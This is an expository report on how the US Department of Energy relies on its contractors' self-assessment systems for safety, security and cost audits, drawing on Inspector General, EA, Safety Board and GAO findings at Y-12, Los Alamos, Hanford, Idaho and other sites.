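Some of these cases fit more than one category. Y-12 graded the camera too low and also failed to fix it, but the grade came first and allowed the delay. Sandia's managers may have noticed some of the weaknesses and recorded them as minor, in which case grading was part of the problem. Nobody at Los Alamos appears to have formally graded the foam, but supervisors treated it as a nuisance, which had the same effect as a low grade.

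An unfixed problem is harder to detect once it has been reported as fixed, because it no longer appears on the list of open issues. In 2011 the Inspector General also found this kind of failure at Lawrence Livermore, which had reported completing some corrections to its program for controlling beryllium, a toxic metal, when it had not finished everything needed to resolve the weaknesses. Neither the laboratory's procedures for closing corrective actions nor those of the federal site office had ensured that the work was done.

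Only some of these failures fit the suspicion that contractors hide bad news. Y-12's contractor listed its broken equipment every day, and federal officials received the list. The quarterly reports were much more positive than the list, but the officials who sent them could have compared the two.

### Bad execution or a bad model

NNSA could reasonably say that its policy had not failed at Y-12, because people there had not made the direct checks it called for. Pantex, under the same policy, graded its cameras as critical and required federal approval for compensatory measures. The Nevada site also seemed to be doing reasonably well. Since the policy seemed to work better at other sites, it was natural to look for the cause at Y-12.

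Some of Y-12's problems also predated DOE's requirement for assurance systems. In January 2004, the Inspector General reported that two guards at Y-12 had seen test scenarios in advance. The office was also told of improper conduct in such tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. In June 2005, it found that guards there had signed attendance sheets for training they had not received. Closer federal supervision had evidently not prevented these problems.

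But another incident at Y-12 shows why better execution might not have been enough. A month after the break-in, DOE's independent inspectors came to give the guards a written knowledge test. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard supervisor's patrol car. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspectors had sent the test to B&W and the local NNSA office so they could check that its questions suited the site. B&W passed it to the guard company, whose supervisors sent it, answers included, to some of the officers who were due to take it. The guard company's staff said they thought it was a training aid and had not meant to cheat, which the Inspector General found hard to believe.

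The inspectors had not wanted to rely on the contractor to review the test. They explained that federal security officials at many sites lacked the detailed knowledge to do it, and the official at Y-12 who received the test said that commenting on it was not his role. The inspectors too cited the "eyes on, hands off" approach at high-security sites as a reason for giving test material to contractors.

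NNSA denied that its way of overseeing contractors had contributed, and blamed a contractor official for abusing a position of trust. The Inspector General refused to change the finding. The contractor had mishandled the test, but it had the test because federal officials did not know enough to review it without help. The Inspector General has the stronger argument, because even if the contractor had kept the questions secret, NNSA would still have depended on it to help examine the contractor's own guards.

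The same problem weakens NNSA's defense of its policy. Federal staff who spend less time on direct checks are likely to lose some of the knowledge and confidence they need to step in when a contractor's information is wrong. The affirmation reviewers had seen no such weakness at Y-12. NNSA can't just blame the site for not following the policy if the policy's own test doesn't distinguish sites that follow it from sites that don't.

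Federal checks failed as well, which is a fair point in defense of self-assessment. Federal officials had the daily list at Y-12, DOE's independent inspectors tested the alarms two months before the break-in without seeing the wider danger, and two field offices missed the problem with the absorbent. Adding federal staff to read the same reports would probably have accomplished little. But several of these checks drew on the contractor's own information, so their failure is better evidence of the risk of relying on that information than of what a separate inspection could find. A federal engineer who tested every feature of the detection equipment at Y-12 might well have found the one that didn't work. Someone with the right training who stood beside the packers at Los Alamos could have asked why the waste was foaming.

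The repair backlog is the clearest evidence against the way NNSA applied its model, because federal officials knew about it but believed they could not act. In the case of the absorbent, federal officials had the authority to stop the packing but did not understand the chemistry.

A finding from outside also doesn't ensure that anyone will fix the problem. In June 2004 the Inspector General recommended that DOE develop a framework for integrating its systems for personnel security and access control, and NNSA replied that it would install a system called Argus at Y-12 (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2015). By 2015 Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without meeting NNSA's requirement to integrate its security systems. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, publicized this finding in *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*. NNSA had known about the problem since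 before DOE required assurance systems, so it would have learned nothing new from a better self-assessment.

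## What outside reviewers found when they rechecked contractors' work

Accident investigations show how self-assessment can fail but not how often, because investigators go where something has already gone wrong. *Independent Assessment of U.S. Department of Energy Contractors' Management of Safety Issues* (2024) describes a more systematic review by DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments (EA). Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, EA specialists examined 3,898 safety issues that nine contractors had logged and concluded that the contractors had mishandled 1,024 of them, or 26 percent.

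### How EA drew its sample

EA chose contractors responsible for high-hazard nuclear facilities. Four of its nine assessments covered national laboratories.

| Contractor | Site | National laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Security (Triad took over in 2018) | Los Alamos | Yes |
| Lawrence Livermore National Security | Lawrence Livermore | Yes |
| Battelle Energy Alliance | Idaho | Yes |
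| UT-Battelle | Oak Ridge | Yes |
| Consolidated Nuclear Security | Y-12 | No |
| Mission Support and Test Services | Nevada National Security Site | No |
| Savannah River Nuclear Solutions | Savannah River Site | No |
| Bechtel National | Hanford waste treatment plant | No |
| Washington River Protection Solutions | Hanford | No |

At most sites, the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments (EA) picked a few areas of work, such as nuclear engineering or fire protection, and experts in each area reviewed a representative sample of issues. The sample was about 400 issues that each contractor had handled over two years, according to EA's slides. At least two members of a core team took part in every assessment to keep the judgments consistent. The reviewers counted an issue as mishandled if the contractor had broken a DOE directive in its contract, its DOE-approved quality assurance program, an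 industry standard it had promised to follow, or its own procedure.

The overall rate depends on which areas EA examined at which sites. Contractors had mishandled 71 percent of the emergency management issues and 65 percent of the fire protection issues, but EA had looked at only one contractor in each of those areas. Without those two areas, the overall rate would be about 23 percent. The rate in industrial hygiene and nuclear maintenance was 11 percent. Rates for individual contractors ranged from 7 to 56 percent, so the average is a poor estimate of the rate at any one site.

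EA also drew its sample from issues that contractors had already recorded, so it excluded hazards that nobody had noticed or that a worker had mentioned to a supervisor who never logged them. The 26 percent therefore measures only how contractors handled recorded problems.

### The three main weaknesses

The first weakness was in who reported problems. The contractors had found about 80 percent or more of their logged issues themselves, which EA took as a sign that they were willing to report problems. But at five of the nine contractors, workers below the rank of supervisor had reported few issues or none. At one site, people could log an issue only after several days of training on the software. Three contractors let only designated staff make entries, so other workers had to go through someone else to log a concern.

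EA compared nine DOE contractors with nuclear power plants. A typical plant, with a staff of 600 to 1,000, logs about 12,000 issues a year, while each contractor logged between 1,000 and 2,100. Power plants record trivial things, such as a handwritten correction to a work instruction, so the gap doesn't mean the contractors were missing thousands of hazards. However, plant representatives told EA that logging small things makes workers more comfortable with the system, and they may then be more likely to use it when something serious happens.

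Contractors' technical experts were also supposed to watch for worsening trends in their own fields. At six contractors, most of these experts left this to quality assurance staff, who looked for statistically significant increases in the number of issues. Someone without a fire engineer's knowledge may not see that a stuck valve and a late inspection have a common cause. EA found 25 worsening trends in nuclear safety programs that the six contractors had not identified or resolved.

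The second weakness was that contractors seldom found out why things had gone wrong. Eight of the nine determined causes for only 1 to 23 percent of the issues in the sample. Six had not done a root cause analysis, the most thorough kind of causal analysis they use, in five years. Six contractors also had not determined the causes of 90 failures of equipment that DOE counts on to keep nuclear facilities safe.

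At one contractor, an object fell in a near miss that could have killed someone. The contractor graded the event lower than its own procedure required, so its staff analyzed it less rigorously. Before they finished, objects fell in two more potentially fatal near misses within three months, and the contractor graded those too low as well. EA concluded that grading the first event correctly and acting on it promptly could have prevented the other two.

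Contractors had graded more than 90 percent of the sampled issues as their procedures required, but the mistakes often involved the issues that mattered most. Six contractors either graded up to 17 percent of their issues too low or gave too low a grade to some that could have had severe consequences. They tended to grade by what had happened instead of what could have happened. For example, a falling object that bruises a worker can look minor even if it would have killed the worker had it landed a few inches over.

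The third weakness was delay. Contractors dealt with about 90 percent of the sampled issues on time, but six contractors were late on up to 14 percent or left potentially serious issues open for long periods. At two sites, problems with fire protection systems had stayed open for more than ten years. Root cause analyses, when contractors did them, typically took over a year, compared with the usual 30 to 60 days at commercial nuclear plants.

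Four contractors had also recorded hundreds of violations and deficiencies as optional "opportunities for improvement", lessons learned or suggestions. Contractors must resolve anything recorded as an issue but may ignore a suggestion, and in many cases they acted late or not at all. In two cases, extensive violations in the programs that qualify people for nuclear work went unresolved for years, and the contractors never determined whether work by possibly unqualified people had affected safety.

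DOE shares the blame for some of this. Its quality assurance order tells contractors to identify the causes of problems, while Order 226.1B requires a thorough cause analysis only for more significant findings. Eight contractors wrote programs that exempted most of their issues from cause analysis, and DOE offices approved nearly all of those programs. A contractor could reasonably say it was following a program DOE had approved. But EA can't have counted every issue without a known cause as mishandled, since the total would then have been far above 26 percent.

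### What the contractors' own figures left out

Some of the figures that can make an assurance system look healthy depend on the decisions EA was checking. For example, the share of issues identified by the contractor counts only logged issues. A contractor could score 100 percent if its workers reported nothing and its managers logged a few easy findings.

Measures of delay had a similar flaw. Five contractors tracked how many corrective actions were overdue, or the average age of their open issues. An action is never overdue if a manager keeps moving its due date, and five contractors let people do this repeatedly with little or no justification. An average can also hide a very old issue among many new ones. If a contractor has 99 issues that have been open for one month and one, a broken sprinkler system, that has been open for ten years, the average age is a little over two months.

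An outside audit of Los Alamos gave a favorable picture because the auditors used the laboratory's own grading of its issues to choose which ones to check. In 2016, the Inspector General had criticized how the laboratory handled serious issues. In a follow-up published in 2022, the auditors reviewed all 40 issues that the laboratory had graded as highly significant since fiscal year 2017 and found that it had handled nearly all of them properly. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments (EA) pointed out that the auditors had not looked at any issues with lower grades. EA's own reviewers had found that the laboratory put less than 1 percent of its issues in the top category and had misgraded serious findings made by EA. Both reviews could be accurate, but the auditors could not have found the main problem, serious issues that were graded too low, in the sample they checked.

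EA found that federal field office staff rarely noticed when a contractor had graded an issue too low, and often agreed with the low grade. The staff may have misjudged significance in the same way as the contractor, in which case access to the contractor's database would not have helped.

Some contractors also did a good job of rechecking their own work. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions re-examined 5 percent of certain closed issues every quarter, and the field office independently checked the results. Livermore reviewed its grading about every two years and graded more accurately than the other contractors. UT-Battelle, at Oak Ridge, used EA's methods to review its own work, and EA later found that it had resolved nearly all the sampled issues on time. EA credited these internal checks with improving performance. That is plausible, but a well-run contractor may also be more likely both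 to check its work and to do it properly.

UT-Battelle works under the assurance clause that DOE's Office of Science uses in place of Order 226.1B. EA noted that the clause does not require contractors to correct issues promptly and recommended changing it. The laboratory did well despite this, but DOE would have less to enforce if a future contractor were slower to correct issues. By July 2026, DOE had not changed the clause in Berkeley Lab's contract.

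### Independent oversight under the August 2026 order

EA works under an order on independent oversight that the Department of Energy reissued on August 5, 2026, as Order 227.1B. EA decides what to examine and must give priority to the greatest risks, such as high-hazard nuclear operations and the protection of weapons material. It has to coordinate its schedule with the offices it reviews. If they can't agree, the dispute can go as high as the Deputy Secretary of Energy, who also makes the final decision on disputed facts and findings. The order places the Deputy Secretary in line management, so an official responsible for the work can settle disputes about its independent review.

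DOE and contractor managers must give EA access to facilities, staff and documents on request, though EA should request only what the planned review needs. EA announces most visits in advance. Before a surprise test, such as an attempt to break into a computer network, it must consult "trusted agents" in the responsible federal offices, who have to keep the details secret. DOE wants as few of these agents as possible because details can leak, as those of a guard test at Y-12 did in 2012.

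After a review, federal managers check the draft for factual errors, and contractors can comment through the field office. EA divides what it reports into several categories:

- *Findings* are deficiencies serious enough to need a high level of management attention.
- Other *deficiencies* are failures to meet a requirement. The site must address them too.
- *Opportunities for improvement* are suggestions that managers may decline.

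If EA sees an imminent danger, it must tell the responsible federal manager as soon as possible and confirm this in writing within 24 hours.

EA cannot order anyone to fix an ordinary finding. The contractor enters the finding in its own issues management system, which may be the same system EA has just described as weak, then plans the correction and tracks it to completion. EA comments on the plan only if the responsible federal manager asks, but it must alert the head of the program office when a finding isn't resolved effectively or on time.

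Under the previous order, which handled findings in the same way, sites often did not fully fix the problems reviewers had found. In a 2022 audit of 18 EA reports on Savannah River and Los Alamos, the Inspector General found that the corrections for nine of the reports did not fully address the problems. That year EA also rechecked 59 of its own findings on emergency management at eight sites and judged that the sites had adequately resolved only 29.

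The new order keeps Order 227.1A's wording for EA's basic duty to evaluate contractors and their federal overseers, but its limits on duplication are probably new. EA may not repeat an assessment that a contractor or federal office has done in the past 12 months or plans to do in the next 12. It also may not duplicate work that is "subject to Contractor Assurance Systems". The passages setting these limits mostly use "shall", while the rest of the order mostly uses "must" and "will", which suggests that someone added them later.

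Taken literally, this would leave EA with very little to do, because a contractor's assurance system is supposed to cover all of its safety work. DOE probably did not mean that, because the same order requires EA to evaluate assurance systems. Where assessments overlap, EA may still look into "material concerns with the adequacy" of the earlier assessment, but it might not have such a concern until it has rechecked some of the work. For the falling object, the contractor's records would have shown a graded event and an analysis under way. EA learned that the grade was wrong by comparing the event with the contractor's procedure.

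The 12-month rule could also let a contractor delay an outside review by scheduling its own assessment of the same subject, and the order does not say how thorough that assessment must be. But the limits should spare laboratories some repeated reviews, and EA can save effort by building on others' good work. Much will depend on how readily EA's leaders treat doubts about a contractor's assessment as material.

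### The Safety Board's review of DOE's own checking

EA visited each of the nine contractors for this assessment once in five years, so the field offices have to do most of the regular rechecking. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022) examines how well equipped the field offices and their headquarters were to do it. The Board's staff studied three headquarters offices and six field offices, including those responsible for Los Alamos, Y-12 and Savannah River. They read documents and interviewed officials but did not inspect any contractor's assurance system.

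The staff concluded that DOE relied on assurance systems without enough documented evidence that the systems were reliable. DOE also had no consistent written criteria, with acceptable thresholds, for judging whether its own safety oversight was effective. The criteria for judging contractors' systems also needed improvement. At Los Alamos, the environmental cleanup office's oversight procedures contained no such criteria, and NNSA's field office listed desirable qualities but had no way to measure them.

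Much of the staff's argument was that having a process doesn't mean it works. A field office meets the requirement for an issues management process if it has one that sorts issues by risk. To assess how well the process works, the staff suggested measuring how long high-risk issues take to correct and how often they recur after correction. NNSA had drawn a similar lesson from the 2012 break-in at Y-12, which its reviewers had given top ratings beforehand.

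After DOE asked for help in 2016, the Energy Facility Contractors Group, the contractors' association, produced a list of best practices and a scale for rating how mature an assurance system is. The Board's staff thought these tools were good but found that some field offices did not use them. The tools also had no threshold for calling a system effective, so each field office had to choose its own.

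DOE replied a year later in its *Report on DOE's, Including NNSA's, Evaluation of Federal Safety Oversight Processes* (2023). It called its existing oversight adequate and defended the flexibility its rules give officials to focus where performance and risk require it. But it agreed that it needed updated criteria for assurance systems and promised to develop them from the association's tools, possibly with numerical thresholds. Contractors know these systems well, so it makes sense to start with their work. DOE would still have to set the passing mark itself, because a contractor has little reason to propose one it might fail.

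The reply was less convincing on how contractors handled safety issues. DOE said there was no sign of a "systemic breakdown" and announced no new initiatives, although it had acknowledged a few paragraphs earlier that EA's nine assessments had revealed "significant and extensive noncompliances". DOE made the first statement while discussing federal oversight, so it may have meant only the systems that its own offices use to track issues. Even so, those offices were supposed to catch the contractors' mistakes.

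DOE also acknowledged a staff shortage. Its Office of Environmental Management was short of 16 specialists to oversee safety systems and was trying to hire 26 more federal staff to monitor facilities day to day. Even when criteria are clear, field offices need enough available staff to apply them.

*Targeted Assessment of Field Elements' Oversight and Evaluations of Contractor Assurance System*, an EA presentation (Probst, 2024), described a separate assessment of how field offices judge contractors' systems. DOE strengthened this part of EA's review guide in August 2025, after EA and the Board's staff both found managers relying on contractors' data without adequately checking that the systems worked. A year later, GAO found that DOE still had not defined what an effective assurance system was.

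### When contractors audited their own costs

DOE relied on contractors to check their own bills for more than 25 years before its Inspector General turned against the practice. Each management and operating contractor submits an annual statement of the costs it has charged to the government. Until 1994, the Inspector General's staff audited these statements with help from accounting firms, but GAO criticized the audits for covering too little and taking too long. DOE and the Inspector General then adopted the Cooperative Audit Strategy, which made the contractors' internal auditors responsible for auditing the statements.

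The Inspector General's staff reviewed the internal auditors' training and qualifications and checked their files for signs that a supervisor had reviewed the work, but did not test the underlying transactions in any depth. DOE's contracting officers approved the annual statements but analyzed only the costs that the internal auditors had questioned. Federal officials were therefore unlikely to notice an improper charge if the contractor's auditors had missed it or chose not to report it.

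In 2017 the DOE Office of Inspector General began auditing some contractors' costs directly. Its report *The Transition to Independent Audits of Management and Operating Contractors’ Annual Statements* (2021) rejected the strategy of relying on contractors' own auditors, partly on legal grounds. The Inspector General's lawyers argued that federal law requires such audits to follow government auditing standards, which demand independence from the organization under audit. The contractors' auditors followed private-sector standards written for people who work inside a company. According to the report, every other federal agency used the government standards for these audits.

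The practical objection was that contractors hired, supervised and paid the people who audited them. At Livermore, Idaho and Oak Ridge, the heads of internal audit had held their jobs for 9 to 30 years and received bonuses of $35,000 to $57,000 that depended on the contractor's award fee. These auditors also decided what to examine and report. An honest auditor could still do good work under these conditions, but DOE could not easily tell when an auditor's work was poor.

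Some cases were much more serious than a poor choice of what to examine. At Savannah River, internal auditors found purchases that nobody had properly approved. The head of audit let officials approve them three years late and left the problem out of the final report. The Inspector General said in 2009 that this contractor's internal audits could not be relied on, but the strategy stayed in place for another 12 years. In 2020 the contractor paid $4 million to settle violations involving improper labor charges.

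At Oak Ridge, a cleanup contractor's internal auditors found that $5.7 million of one subcontractor's $30.7 million in costs had no supporting documents. The auditors did not explicitly question these costs or refer them to the contracting officer, and the government did not learn of the problem from them. In 2016 the subcontractor's owner pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the government, in a scheme that used false invoices to channel money to the son of the cleanup contractor's president.

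Subcontracts need a cost audit if their price varies with costs, but not if it is fixed. In several samples, the Inspector General also found that contractors had wrongly labeled between 16 and 25 percent of subcontracts as fixed-price, which removed them from the audit schedule. At Livermore, internal auditors covered only $32 million of $252 million in subcontract costs over three fiscal years.

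When the Inspector General's staff tested the accounts, they found problems that the internal audits had missed. At Idaho they questioned $26 million because the contractor had improperly reallocated overhead costs at the end of the year. The contractor's head of audit had earlier helped approve the accounting method. A questioned cost is one that the government may refuse to pay, so the figure is not a measure of money lost. Some of the report's other examples came from drafts that contractors could still dispute.

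Berkeley Lab had problems too, with the Inspector General finding improper year-end accounting and weaknesses in how the internal auditors assessed risk, drew samples and documented their work. The lab's internal audit director answers to the University of California's governing board on audit matters, which can protect auditors from pressure but doesn't correct poor methods.

The Inspector General had a stake in the matter, since it was asking for work and money that would go largely to its own office. It also could not prove that independent auditors would have caught these problems, and its own audits before 1994 had been slow. But in Idaho, federal auditors did find a large error in costs that the contractor's auditors had already reviewed.

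DOE agreed to move to independent audits. The Inspector General planned to start with the fiscal year 2020 statements for as many of the 23 management and operating contracts as it could afford to cover. It could use its own staff, private accounting firms, or the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits the military's contractors, to do the work under government standards. The Inspector General estimated that the full program would need about 87 people and $18.75 million a year, and could recover as much as $48.75 million.

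The second figure is a rough guess, which the Inspector General made by multiplying the cost by 2.6, the return that the defense agency had reported on similar audits in 2019. DOE's contractors may not overcharge at the same rate as the military's, and recoveries should fall if better audits discourage improper claims. The Inspector General also lacked detailed data on how many hours the contractors' auditors had spent on this work, so it could not estimate what the government would save by ending it. Even so, the audits would cover their cost if they recovered about two-fifths of the predicted amount.

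## The 2026 GAO audit of assurance systems at three cleanup sites

DOE still relies on contractors to assess their own safety and management, though it has agreed to stop relying on them to audit their own costs. In an audit published on August 26, 2026, GAO examined three large cleanup sites and found that DOE's Office of Environmental Management (EM) mostly could not tell whether the contractors' assessments there were sound. Two field offices had declared their contractors' assurance systems effective without defining "effective", and EM headquarters had no working method for checking what the field offices told it.

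### Three cleanup contracts

EM is responsible for 15 contaminated sites and estimates that the remaining work could last until 2100 and cost between $641 billion and $840 billion. A Senate report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2024 called for the audit, and GAO worked on it for almost two years. Its staff studied contracts, assurance documents and performance ratings, interviewed federal and contractor officials, and visited the Idaho site.

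| Site | Cleanup contractor | Contract value in November 2024 | Field office's verdict on the assurance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Central Plateau Cleanup Company | $10 billion | Effective |
| Idaho | Idaho Environmental Coalition | About $6.4 billion | Effective |
| Los Alamos | Newport News Nuclear BWXT-Los Alamos (N3B) | About $2.1 billion | None given |

None of these companies runs a national laboratory. At Idaho and Los Alamos they clean up old waste and buildings, while Battelle Energy Alliance and Triad run the laboratories. The cleanup contractors worked under Order 226.1B, so their experience is evidence of how that order works in practice, but little evidence of how well Battelle or Triad assess themselves.

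GAO chose the contracts for their size and purpose, among other reasons, and warned that the results do not generalize to other sites. This warning applies less to GAO's findings about EM headquarters, which oversees all 15 sites with the same staff and procedures.

### Effective by no stated standard

Every two years, EM headquarters is supposed to collect a declaration from each field office and contractor on whether the contractor's assurance and safety management systems work. The latest declarations GAO could examine covered 2021 and 2022.

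The Idaho field office declared that the site's assurance system provided evidence that work was safe, secure and compliant, but included no objective evidence to support that declaration. Hanford's field office called its contractor's system "fully implemented", which means only that the system's parts exist. NNSA's reviewers had made much the same mistake at Y-12.

The Los Alamos field office hired an outside evaluator to help it assess N3B's system but did not give an overall judgment. It reported that N3B had a basic system but could not effectively find its own significant issues, and that the system's metrics were too simple to warn of trouble. The office also admitted that its own oversight had not focused on whether the system worked. Its answer was arguably the most useful of the three.

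The two favorable declarations also described problems. Idaho's field office reported a serious violation of the rules for controlling hazardous energy, which are meant to keep equipment from starting up or releasing power while someone is working on it. At Hanford, poor work planning had led EM to demand a formal corrective action plan. These events do not prove that either system was ineffective, since even a good assurance system can't prevent every accident. But neither office had defined "ineffective," so it is hard to see what event could have changed the rating.

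DOE has come close to a definition elsewhere. DOE's *Contractor Assurance System* (2026), a review guide that EA issued at the end of January, gives the objective as ensuring that the system is "adequately controlling the work, managing risks", using feedback and improving performance. EM used similar words in a 2021 memorandum about fees. The aim is reasonable, but an official still needs to know, for instance, how many badly closed issues are too many.

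Both contractor and DOE personnel want clearer criteria. The contractors' association surveyed both groups across the department in March 2026. According to GAO, 62 percent of the contractor respondents (about 23 people) considered their systems "effective", while 67 percent of the DOE respondents (about 16 people) considered them "somewhat effective". Only 37 contractor personnel (25 percent) and 24 DOE personnel (41 percent) responded, and the association had reached the DOE personnel through its members' contacts. It is plausible that contractors rate their systems more highly than DOE does, since NNSA officials complained a decade earlier that contractors weren't self-critical enough, but the survey can't show how large the gap is.

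### Thirteen badly closed issues at Hanford

In January 2024 the Hanford contractor reviewed a sample of 33 issues from January 2022 to October 2023, all at its two highest significance levels. According to GAO, the contractor found that it had closed 13 of them improperly and without enough documentation. Field office officials described an issue at the top level as one that should never happen again. The contractor has to analyze the causes of such an issue, plan and carry out a correction, and follow up.

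If the contractor chose the 33 issues at random, the true share of badly closed ones could plausibly have been from about 25 to 55 percent. Some of the 13 may have involved good repairs with bad paperwork. Even so, the sampled issues were the ones the contractor had graded most serious, so mistakes in grading can't explain the result. A second internal review found that the contractor's root cause analyses lacked detail and did not support their conclusions, which led to inadequate corrections.

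The contractor deserves credit for these findings. The field office probably did not have the 13-in-33 figure when it wrote its declaration, which headquarters had requested nine months before the review. But a federal official could have read 33 closed files, which would have been a better basis for a rating than a list of the system's parts.

### Fifteen radiological events at Idaho

Between June 2024 and February 2025, the Idaho contractor recorded 15 events in which its workers broke radiation protection rules. Most happened during routine work. Workers ignored the boundaries of controlled areas or entered them without a dosimeter, which measures radiation dose. The contractor judged that the events had put workers at risk of overexposure and could have spread contamination.

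An Idaho official told GAO that this showed how an assurance system can expose a bad trend. GAO pointed out that one could also call the system ineffective, because the problem had recurred 15 times before anyone identified the trend.

Both readings are defensible, partly because nobody had established how many such events were normal. If workers had previously made this kind of mistake once or twice a year, the third event in a few months should have prompted an inquiry. If they had always made about two a month, this was an old problem that people had gotten used to. The field office could have settled the question in advance with a rule, such as one requiring the contractor to look for a common cause after three similar events within 60 days. Officials would then only have had to check whether the contractor had acted on time.

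Later events make the favorable reading harder to defend. According to DNFSB's *INL Report for July 2025* (2025), the contractor had analyzed the common causes and made corrections, but they did not work. On July 7, 2025, a maintenance worker entered a controlled area without a dosimeter. The next day, an operator who had not read the posted signs entered a radiation area after signing out of the required work permit. The same day, another employee walked into a posted area without noticing that his dosimeter had fallen off its lanyard; a colleague found it in the parking lot.

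On July 9 the contractor's managers called a stand-down on radiation protection. They added briefings and training. They had already begun requiring everyone to touch their dosimeter before entering a posted area. Each event was minor and, on its own, fell below the reporting threshold, so the managers were right to act on the pattern.

The contractor therefore found the trend, failed to correct it, and then recognized that it had failed. A single rating of "effective" or "ineffective" leaves out most of that. DOE would learn more by separately rating how soon a contractor spots a pattern and whether its corrections last.

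### The training breakdown at Los Alamos

In August 2023, N3B's own staff discovered that they could not confirm the training of people who operated, supervised and managed nuclear facilities. They stopped field work at several sites, according to *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 18, 2023*, by Boussouf and Gutowski (2023), the Safety Board's resident inspectors at Los Alamos. Managers then paused work at Area G, a nuclear waste site, and stopped it the next morning.

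N3B had inherited its training program from the previous contractor in 2018 and promised in 2020 to set up its own requalification program. It never satisfactorily completed that program or properly implemented key parts of DOE's training order, according to *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending September 15, 2023* (Boussouf and Gutowski, 2023). To get people back to work, N3B compared each person's known qualifications with the order and retrained them where necessary, starting with those who performed required safety checks.

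*Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending December 29, 2023* (Gutowski, 2023) notes that managers had released most activities one at a time by the end of the year, but the stop-work order on training was still in place. Field office officials told GAO that the breakdown had delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

A field office official considered the stop-work order a sign that the assurance system was not working well, and headquarters officials listed an absence of work stoppages among the signs of a good system. This seems to me a risky measure, because if stoppages count against a contractor, its managers have a reason to keep working while they quietly repair the records. N3B's system had failed during the years when nobody dealt with the missing qualifications, but stopping work was the right decision once its staff had found the gap.

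An independent review that N3B's senior managers requested in 2023 found other reasons for not reporting problems. Staff were reluctant to enter issues in the system, and managers pressed them to grade issues as low significance. Many saw the assurance system as an obstacle to the work. This may be the most revealing evidence in the audit, because a database of issues and their grades doesn't show whether managers pressed for low ones.

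### What headquarters did not know

EM headquarters tracked 64 issues across all its sites in 2024 and 2025. The Hanford contractor alone logged 2,734 issues in fiscal year 2024, and the Hanford field office tracked 346 for that contractor.

Headquarters tracked only what its own reviewers and independent bodies had found. The gap between 64 and 2,734 is less damning than it looks, because headquarters has no reason to follow every missing signature at Hanford.

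More seriously, officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the 64 issues or how those issues had shaped their plans. They said they looked for a "proper mix" but did not say what that meant. None of the 64 came from Idaho, although the time when headquarters might have noticed the radiological events there included eight months within or just before its tracking period. Headquarters officials had not heard of the 15 events, though the field office said it had described them in a quarterly report. They also did not know about the concerns that two independent reviews had raised about N3B's system in 2023 and 2025.

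Headquarters would have struggled to compare the sites because they graded issues on different scales. The Idaho contractor uses five levels and its field office three, while N3B uses three and its field office four. Hanford's field office introduced common terms and grades for its contractors in 2022, and officials there said this let them compare contractors and spot trends. Headquarters officials agreed that common terms would help but thought they would be hard to impose on existing contracts.

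Even if the sites used common terms, their issue counts would still need interpretation. The Hanford contractor logged 1,908 issues in fiscal year 2025, 30 percent fewer than the year before. The drop could mean that the site had fewer problems or that people reported fewer of them, and someone would have to check the site to find out which.

DOE requires headquarters to plan and carry out assessments of its field offices, but EM officials told GAO that they drew up no annual schedules from 2020 to 2023. They have written schedules since 2024 but have not carried them out. The 2024 and 2025 schedules included a review of the field offices' effectiveness declarations. Because that review did not take place, nobody at headquarters formally checked the ratings from Hanford and Idaho. Officials did carry out narrower reviews, such as those DOE requires before a nuclear facility starts up, and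 sent staff to help understaffed field offices.

### Fewer people to do the checking

GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that EM's federal staff fell from 1,272 in fiscal year 2023 to 856 at the end of fiscal year 2025, and that 45 percent of the positions EM had said it needed were vacant. Of the 409 people who left in fiscal year 2025, 312 took the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, which let them stay on paid leave for several months before leaving. EM had 19 nuclear engineers left and 23 vacant nuclear engineer positions.

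The field offices in the audit had vacancy rates of 38 percent at Idaho, 46 percent at Hanford and 62 percent at Los Alamos. The Spokesman-Review reported that Hanford's federal workforce dropped from 305 to 209 in one year.

Facility representatives, who watch the contractor's work on site, are the staff best placed to notice what a self-assessment has missed. Government Executive's *Nuclear waste oversight at risk as staffing vacancies mount, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 44 percent of these positions were vacant. Los Alamos had one facility representative left, and the Carlsbad office, which oversees the WIPP repository, had none.

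An EM spokesperson told the publication that the office "remains fully equipped with the expertise necessary" for its critical projects. EM planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal year 2026, some of them from elsewhere in DOE, but new staff will take time to replace those who left. *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds* (Barber, 2026) reported that, according to Hanford officials, someone with two to five years at the site can still count as a new hire.

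EM may also decide that it needs fewer people. It was proposing a staffing level of 950, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026). With 856 people on staff, that level would put the vacancy rate at about 10 percent without EM hiring anyone. A reorganized office might need fewer people, but EM told GAO that it did not plan to reduce the work to match.

EM officials expect to rely more on contractors' assurance systems because EM is short of staff. NNSA's field offices said the same in 2013. A staff shortage doesn't make a contractor's information more reliable, and it leaves fewer people to test it.

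Outside scrutiny has also weakened. In 2026 the Safety Board stopped posting its inspectors' routine site reports, the kind that recorded the events at Idaho and Los Alamos, while it worked with DOE on a review of sensitive information. The Board also said that EM and NNSA were denying it access to records, meetings and staff, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

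### Fees that did not depend on assurance

GAO found no evidence that EM had withheld any fee because of a poorly performing assurance system at the three sites in fiscal years 2022 through 2024. At Idaho and Los Alamos, EM considered assurance only as part of broader ratings for management or quality. At Hanford, officials relied on the annual performance ratings that federal agencies consult when awarding contracts, and the contracting officer could not recall lowering a rating because of assurance problems.

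The fees involved were small in any case. The part of the Idaho fee that covered assurance, among other things, was worth between $1 million and $5.2 million a year, on a contract of about $430 million a year. At Los Alamos, the management category was worth about $278,000 in fiscal year 2022, roughly 0.1 percent of N3B's average annual funding.

GAO warned that this increases the risk of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A contractor that neglects its self-assessments saves effort and avoids awkward findings now, and if a problem it missed later stops work for three months, the government will pay much of the cost under cost reimbursement. GAO also used the term for the temptation to underreport risks or overstate progress.

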